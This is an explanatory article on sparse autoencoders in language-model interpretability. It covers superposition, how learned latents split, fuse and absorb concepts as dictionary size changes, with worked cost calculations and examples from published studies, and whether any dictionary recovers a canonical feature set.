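# Feature splitting and dictionary size: do sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features?

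## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a canonical feature set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts a person can understand. It describes each signal as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of learned directions. The researcher chooses the dictionary's length before training, and the entries change with that choice. Where a small dictionary has one broad entry, a larger one often has several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Researchers therefore disagree over whether SAEs find components that the larger network itself has or only produce one of many useful descriptions.

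### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations, and together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron.

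Interpreting a neural network one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore gives little information about what the input contains.

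The leading explanation has two parts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French") has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength on this input. On nearly every input, zᵢ is zero for nearly all features. The other part is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with n. Features with almost perpendicular directions interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few are active together.

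*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as when no feature is active, so the three features fit into two dimensions only because they rarely occur together.

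Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

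That experiment shows superposition among features that the experimenters had made. The evidence in a language model is less direct, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

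The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network may use properties nobody has thought of yet. They tentatively adopt the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular.

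### The autoencoder and its settings

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. An entry is called a latent. It consists of an activation fᵢ, which says how strongly it fires on an input, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

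‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S penalises descriptions that use many latents, and λ sets the price of using them.

The researcher chooses the two settings that matter most here. The first is the dictionary size or width, m, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The second is sparsity, usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

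There are several ways to impose sparsity:

- The L1 penalty, used in the early work, sets S to the sum of the latents' activations. It also rewards making an active latent weaker than it should be, which damages the reconstruction. Decoder directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its activations, lengthen its directions and escape the penalty.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
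- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so that k becomes an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

These objectives reward an SAE for accurate and sparse reconstruction, not for finding the network's own components. Researchers hope that the true components are what make such reconstruction possible. Sparsity pressure can also distort the result by splitting or merging concepts that a faithful account would treat differently.

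Latents, which belong to the SAE, are therefore distinct from features, which belong to the network. Whether a particular latent captures a feature is an empirical question. The early papers called both "features", which makes it easy to mistake a count of latents for a count of features. The largest published dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. Neither number is an estimate of how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues cite a similar warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

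### Comparing latents from different dictionaries

To ask whether two dictionaries agree, one needs a measure of when two latents are the same. The usual one is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In high dimensions, random directions are usually close to perpendicular. For example, the activations passed between layers of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are therefore strongly similar, but still far from identical, since their directions are about 45 degrees apart. Latents from SAEs of different sizes can be compared this way if the SAEs were trained at the same place in a network, because their latents' directions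 then lie in the same space.

Cosine similarity compares the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction, but not when the latents fire. In practice, latents with similar directions often fire on similar inputs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine and the similarity of the activations were closely correlated (R² = 0.87), though this may not hold for other SAEs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two measures can disagree completely even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents may point in the same direction and never fire on the same input, or fire in perfect proportion while pointing at right angles. The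 number of latents counted as shared between two SAEs therefore depends on the measure used.

### What "canonical" means

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it includes everything the network represents, and atomic means that no unit decomposes into simpler units of the same kind. A set can have one of these properties without another. For example, if a network represented only "cat" and "car", a dictionary containing just "cat" would be atomic but incomplete, and one containing "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" would be complete but not atomic.

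A canonical set of features would be roughly a parts list for a network. Interpretability researchers first hoped that the parts would be neurons, but polysemanticity ruled that out, and they turned to SAEs instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly aims for a dictionary that contains a direction approximately equal to each "ground truth" feature of the network.

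Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them tightly clustered. A dictionary too small to hold them all would return broader latents that represent the same features less specifically. Feature splitting would then occur because a larger dictionary can separate features that a smaller one combines. If so, getting the dictionary size exactly right matters less than it might seem, and a small dictionary serves as a summary of a large one.

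They were more cautious about this than later citations suggest. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that some features might vary continuously along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, in which case asking for the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. They also kept finding more and rarer features as they used larger dictionaries, with no sign of an end.

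### Why agreement across sizes matters

A dictionary can be compared directly with a network's actual features only in toy models, where the experimenter puts the features in. Nobody has a list of the actual features of a trained language model, and SAEs are meant to find them. Bricken and colleagues, who described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information in the dictionary and its activations, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents were. They relied instead on manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models.

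Reconstruction error does not show which dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. The error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between about 35 and 44, so there was no point at which a larger dictionary made the error worse. Scores for how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires are no more reliable as a guide. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

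The remaining test is stability. If a network has one set of features and SAEs find it, then dictionaries trained with different settings should agree, at least once they are large enough. Persistent disagreement means that some of the dictionaries, possibly all, contain something other than that set, and a unit that disappears whenever the researcher changes a setting is a poor candidate for a part of the network. Agreement is weaker evidence, because SAEs share a training objective and may all make the same mistakes as a result.

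### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that SAEs "do not find canonical units" can slide into two others that need separate arguments.

Taken literally, the claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not find a canonical set of features is about the method. The claim is that no dictionary size makes an SAE return a unique, complete and atomic set. Leask and colleagues defend this with evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and note that they did not study very large SAEs. Researchers can establish or refute the claim by training dictionaries and examining them.

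SAEs could differ from one another even if the network has a canonical set of features, because each SAE has a limited size, its own training data and only approximate reconstruction. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the network has such a set. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which it would. They assume that activations are sums of at most K feature directions, that the directions do not overlap too much, and that inputs contain a rich enough range of combinations. Under these assumptions, any exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity is the same dictionary, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. The theorem does not show that language models meet the assumptions, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the true number of atomic features is unknown and that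 nothing in a learned dictionary shows whether it has recovered them.

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective, but they also advise trying several widths to see which suits the task. These positions differ, because if the task determines the right width, one researcher can choose wrongly and another can point it out. Whether researchers are free to choose the granularity is also a separate question from whether a canonical set of features exists. Even if a network has a definite list of atomic features, a coarser description might be more useful for studying its behaviour. And one level of description might predict the network's behaviour better than the others even if no such list exists.

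## How latents divide as the dictionary grows

Researchers can see how dictionary size affects the latents by decomposing the same activations with dictionaries of several sizes and comparing the results. A latent in a smaller dictionary persists if the larger one contains a near copy of it, and divides if several narrower latents replace it. A latent in the larger dictionary is new if the smaller one has nothing like it.

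Leask and colleagues give clear examples from GPT-2 small of a latent that persists in a larger dictionary and a latent that is new there. One latent in their 768-latent dictionary has a counterpart in the next size up, which has 1,536 latents. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and fire strongly on the same inputs. The larger dictionary also has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

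The best-known examples of latents dividing come from two Anthropic papers, published in 2023 and 2024, that used early SAEs with an L1 penalty. These are individual cases, so they show that latents can divide but not how often they do. Later work has found the same pattern, and *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports it outside language models, in networks that mark regions in medical images. Dictionaries 8 times as wide as the activations gave broad latents, while dictionaries 32 times as wide split those latents and had many more that never fire.

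### Base64 and mathematics

In their 2023 experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained a series of increasingly large dictionaries on a one-layer transformer, roughly the simplest language model with polysemantic neurons. They kept the L1 penalty the same throughout. The first three dictionaries had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

The most detailed example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

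Two of the three latents are easy to describe. One fires mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of almost the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It normally merges two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is evidence that the next character is not a digit. The network can therefore predict better by treating letters and digits differently.

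The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings on which each latent fired most strongly. The examples for this latent contained stretches of ASCII text (plain letters, digits and punctuation), while none of the top examples for the other two did. The researchers were not looking for this distinction, so it is harder to dismiss as an interpretation they imposed. However, the evidence for it concerns only when the latent fires, whereas for letters and digits there is also a difference in what the network predicts.

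The three latents have similar decoder directions, so they make similar contributions to the reconstruction. Their encoder directions, which determine when each latent fires, are further apart, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases.

Technical writing divides in the same way. The smallest dictionary has three latents for it, one of which fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". At 16,384 latents there are separate ones for particular fields:

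| Field | Next words that the latent promotes |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found hundreds of latents for "the" alone. The network itself may store "the, in physics" as a unit, or the sparsity penalty may create the combination.

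The division of latents also explained an apparent bug in small dictionaries, where some latents fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seem a poor use of this layer's capacity, because a network can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without the layer. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents that fire in different contexts and promote different continuations. They interpreted the single "P" latent as a combination of these.

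### Matching latents across sizes

A latent "splits" only in the sense that researchers match it to several latents in a larger, separately trained dictionary. The splits they find depend on how they match latents.

Bricken and colleagues compared latents by when they fire rather than by their decoder directions, using a measure called masked cosine similarity. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations on only the tokens where the first fires, did the same for the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. They connected the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4.

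The masking matters because a narrow latent fires on only some of the tokens where a broad one fires. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on 10 of those. Over all tokens, their cosine similarity is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32, which would fall below the threshold. With masking, the similarity is computed only on the 10 tokens where the narrow latent fires, and it is 1.

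The same property inflates the scores of broad latents. A latent that fired equally on every token would score highly against almost any latent with fairly even activations, so a link shows that two latents overlap, but not necessarily that one split from the other. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold only to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing some of its richness, and they had to match the "P" latents by hand.

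In the resulting graph, latents at one size both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so a narrow latent can have several broad "parents" and the graph is not a tree. This fits poorly with the simple picture in which a larger dictionary only subdivides the categories of a smaller one.

### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, because a one-layer model might have been a special case. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the network. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

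| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents come from a map of the latents around one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest dictionary, with distance measured by the cosine similarity of decoder directions. Latents for other places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to the bridge latent. Those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further out, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere in the world, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. In this neighbourhood, one general San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary is replaced by two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number grows roughly in proportion to the number of live latents,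 though this is a single cluster and may not be typical.

The same map also contains new latents. The two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest has no counterpart nearby, and even its closest latents do not seem related. So the larger dictionaries did not use all of their extra capacity to split latents that the smallest one already had.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

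Templeton and colleagues then asked which concepts have their own latent at each dictionary size. They gave Sonnet a short text ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet can list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. The network evidently represents features that the dictionary lacks.

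What decides whether a concept gets a latent is largely how often it occurs. Chemical elements that the training text mentions often almost always have one, and elements that it mentions rarely or never do not. Larger dictionaries reach further down the list. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and found roughly the same threshold in all four. A concept has an even chance of its own latent when its frequency is slightly below

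1 / (number of live latents)

For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If this pattern holds for larger dictionaries, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest one had.

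Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary had N live latents, one for each of the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as observed. This explanation is incomplete, because some latents divide common concepts instead, as the eleven latents for San Francisco show.

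There are several reasons not to read the threshold as a fact about Sonnet itself:

- The SAEs' training text closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet, so the experiment cannot show which of the two frequencies matters. If it is the first, a missing latent may mean only that the SAE saw too few examples.
- The researchers counted occurrences by searching for a concept's name as a separate word, which overcounts ambiguous names such as "lead".
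- A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

When a rare element gets its own latent in a larger dictionary, that latent may be new, carrying information the smaller dictionary lacked, or it may have divided from broader chemistry latents that already expressed the information. Counting dedicated latents cannot distinguish these cases. Leask and colleagues later distinguished them systematically by moving latents between dictionaries and measuring the effect on reconstruction.

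### A latent that develops holes

In another small model, the outcome fell between persistence and division. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained reference dictionaries of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents at several places in a four-layer transformer. The transformer was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories. The smaller dictionaries often had latents for broad concepts, which the larger ones tended to break up.

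Their main example begins with a dictionary of 300 latents, one of which fires on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", and names such as Lily and Sue. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, also lists rarer cases, including "daughter", "queen", "pink" and "doll".

The 1,000-latent dictionary has a latent that looks almost identical to the original, but it often fails to fire on "Lily" or "Sue". Two other latents fire instead, one on "Sue" and one on "Lily" and similar names such as "Lila" and "Luna". This is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent handles. The original latent might therefore seem to have persisted if we compare only the two general latents, but to have divided if we look only at the names.

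The information that Lily is female is now part of the decoder direction of the Lily latent, which adds both "female" and "Lily" to the reconstruction. It no longer shows in the activations, because no single latent fires on all the female words. But the larger dictionary makes explicit that Lily and Sue are different names, which the smaller one did not.

Neither account identifies a female-words latent in the dictionaries of 30 or 100 latents, or follows this one to those of 3,000 and 10,000. Nabeshima compares it with the latent whose activations correlate best with it in a separately trained standard dictionary of 25,000 latents. That latent fires only on variants of "she". Nabeshima describes this as the end of a common sequence in which a general latent appears, develops holes, and breaks up into many specific ones. The activations then don't show that the network treats the names as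 having something in common. Nabeshima designed the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside a large one, to keep the general latent alongside the specific ones.

The example was hand-picked, and what it shows again depends on how latents are matched. To draw their trees, Bussmann and colleagues used a one-directional version of masked cosine similarity, computed only on tokens where the latent from the larger dictionary fires, with a stricter threshold of 0.6. Some latents still had several parents. The published trees show only the closest parent, so they look more orderly than the actual relations between latents. Bussmann and colleagues warn against reading the trees as a full picture of the network's structure.

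## Why training for sparsity splits, absorbs and fuses concepts

Changes like these could reflect how a language model organises its concepts, but the SAE's training objective is enough to produce them. Suppose that an SAE with decoder directions of length 1 reconstructs an activation vector x exactly. Leaving the constant offset aside, the L1 penalty on that input is the sum of the latents' strengths, and by the triangle inequality

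f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ ≥ ‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ‖ = ‖x‖

The two sides are equal only if all the active latents point in the same direction. The exact reconstruction of an input with the lowest sparsity penalty therefore uses a single latent that points in the input's direction. A practical dictionary can't have a latent for every input, but it can have latents for common combinations of concepts, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them.

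### Fusing a colour with a shape

Leask and colleagues illustrate feature composition with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary with one latent per property has six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine latents, only one of which is active on a blue square.

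To compare the L1 penalties, suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present with strength 1. Separate latents each fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. A "blue square" latent must also have a direction of length 1, so it points along (blue + square)/√2 and fires with strength √2.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
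| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so the larger one has the lower loss for any positive weight on the penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but training it similarly favors fused latents, because a fused latent takes up one of the k places instead of two and leaves a place for something else in the input.

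The nine latents carry no more information than the six, and they are less convenient for studying colour. Blue things are split among three latents, one for each shape, so no single latent fires on all of them.

The number of latents required limits composition. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 fused ones. If any five of 100 independent features can occur together, there are about 75 million combinations. An SAE can therefore fuse only a small share of the possible combinations, and it gains most from fusing the common ones.

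Concepts that vary in strength are harder to fuse, but fusing them can still lower the L1 penalty. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, a "blue square" latent alone gets the proportions wrong. Firing it at 0.71 and a "blue" latent at 0.5 reconstructs the input exactly, with an L1 penalty of 1.21 instead of the 1.5 from separate "blue" and "square" latents. Both solutions use two latents, so fusing has no advantage in this example under a direct limit on the number of active latents.

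### Early arguments and a disputed experiment

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) had already argued that the L1 penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual ones. Till also worried that SAEs might miss some rarer features altogether, since a latent used for a common combination can't be used for a rare feature.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on a tiny network with two hidden dimensions. There were four features in two pairs, and each input combined one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape. The network stored the members of each pair in opposite directions, so the four features formed a cross. SAEs trained on the hidden activations mostly learned the diagonals of the cross, each of which combines one feature from each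 pair. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the penalty did not reliably prevent this. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature instead, the SAEs found the original four more often, but still not consistently.

Till had suggested penalising latents for having similar directions. This did not help here, because the diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the arms of the cross.

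Commenters on the post questioned whether the SAEs had made a mistake. In the simplest version of the experiment, the two features on each input always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. Anders agreed that in this case the SAE was not really learning composed features, because the diagonals described the data better. Another commenter argued more generally that an SAE is trained only on the activations, which do not record which axes the experimenters had in mind.

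Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly because this lowers the L1 penalty. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty averages about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals, compared with 1 along the cross.

The experiment confirms that optimizing an SAE's objective can make it learn features other than the ones the experimenters chose. But it is a poor guide to how often this happens in language models. Its four features, in two pairs, have only four combinations, so fusing them takes no extra latents. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features in larger sets, where each combination is rare.

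### Splitting a general concept

Colours and shapes are independent of each other, but many concepts are nested. Commas, full stops and question marks are all punctuation. Suppose that a network represents each of these marks as the sum of a shared "punctuation" direction and a direction of its own. If all four directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the three marks are equally common, possible dictionaries compare as follows:

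| Dictionary | Latents | Active per mark | L1 cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| One general latent and three specific ones | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three specific latents that include the shared direction | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The single latent in the smallest dictionary points at the average of the three marks, so it doesn't capture which mark is present. A larger dictionary can remove that error with either three latents or four. The four-latent dictionary matches the network's own directions exactly, but it incurs a higher sparsity penalty than the three-latent one. Training therefore favours feature splitting, in which three latents replace the single one, even when there is room for a fourth.

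Bussmann and colleagues point out that each specific latent's decoder direction still includes the shared direction, just as the Lily latent's included "female". But no single latent fires on all three marks, even though the network may use the general concept.

### Absorbing a general concept

A concept splits completely only if specific latents cover every case of it. Thousands of words start with S, for example, but a dictionary may have individual latents for only some of them. The general latent then remains but doesn't fire on the words that have their own latents, as happened with the female-words latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and traced it to hierarchies, in which one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent).

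Let p be the direction of the parent, "starts with S", and c the direction of the child, the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activation is p + c on "short" and p on other words that start with S. If each feature has its own latent, the L1 cost is 2 on "short" and 1 on the other words. Two changes make the description cheaper:

- The decoder direction of the "short" latent changes from c to (p + c)/√2, so this latent now supplies both parts of the activation.
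- The encoder direction of the "starts with S" latent changes from p to p − c. Its strength on "short" becomes (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, and on other S words it is still 1.

The reconstruction is still exact, and the sparsity penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. Fusing colours with shapes required nine latents instead of six, but here the number stays at two. Absorption can therefore occur even in a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features.

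Training can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the amount of absorption with a number δ that runs from 0 to 1. On "short", the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ, and the child latent supplies the missing δp. They prove that the cost falls steadily as δ increases. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, which brings the cost down from 2 to 1. If its length stays at 1, the cost on "short" is

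(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls the whole way, from 2 to 1.41, so gradient descent can reach the absorbed solution without passing through a worse one.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features in a space of 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features occur only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing when both were present. The other two features were unaffected. Absorption occurred even though, with decoder directions of length 1, it reduces the average L1 penalty for the nested pair only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

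The effect is weaker but still present in less tidy data. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent usually still fired alongside the child's, but more weakly (0.22 instead of 1 in one example). When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed clear absorption in a similar test with 12 features.

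### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct label they knew for every input. They chose the first letter of a word, which Google's Gemma 2 2B can usually name after a few examples in the prompt. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations. They then compared each probe with latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs that have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

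No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer but fired on more of the wrong words.

In one SAE at layer 3, the main latent for "starts with S" was a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that accounts for both false positives and misses, where 1 is perfect). It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

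The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Someone who compared only the directions could easily miss this contribution.

The researchers then checked whether the network used that contribution. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the network's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The network was therefore relying on the "short" latent for the information that the word starts with S.

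To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first allowed for ordinary splits. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, which together still cover the letter. They then counted a word as absorbed if it met three conditions:

- The probe identified the letter correctly, but all of the letter's own latents were silent.
- Some other latent had by far the largest effect on the network's answer.
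- That latent's direction had at least a slight similarity to the probe's.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Both trends fit the sparsity argument, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and a lower L0 puts more pressure on the SAE to use few latents.

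The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the test misses words on which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the network has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S. Many concepts overlap less neatly, so the rates may not carry over to them.

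### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both be stable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives splitting and absorption from a more general condition that the latents must satisfy if no small change to them can reduce the loss. The derivation assumes nothing about how the data arose, but it idealises the SAE by dropping the encoder and letting each latent take whatever non-negative strength minimises the loss on each input.

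The condition uses a rescaled version of each latent's strength:

uⱼ = fⱼ / (average of fⱼ over all inputs) − 1

This equals −1 when latent j is off, and it averages zero. For any two latents i and j, the condition requires that

min uⱼ ≤ −cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≤ max uⱼ

where the minimum and maximum are over the inputs on which latent i is off. The full condition covers all the latents together. If u(x) is the list of rescaled strengths on input x, then

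−(cos(dᵢ, d₁), …, cos(dᵢ, dₘ)) ∈ conv{u(x) : fᵢ(x) = 0}

Here conv means the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. Roughly, when one latent is off, the others must still vary by at least some amount that depends on the angles between the decoder directions.

Suppose that a dictionary has one latent for all dogs and one for labradors. Whenever the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent is off too, so its rescaled strength on those inputs is always −1. The condition then requires −cos(dog, labrador) = −1, so the pair is unstable unless the two directions are identical.

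A small change shows why. Whenever "labrador" fires, reduce the strength of "dog" by ε times the strength of "labrador", and tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog" to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and for small ε the average L1 cost changes by approximately

−ε × (1 − cos(dog, labrador)) × (average strength of "labrador")

This is negative unless the directions coincide, so the change helps whenever they differ. The change is also the first step of absorption. If "labrador" sometimes fired while "dog" was off, the same change would require a negative strength for "dog" on those inputs, which SAEs do not allow.

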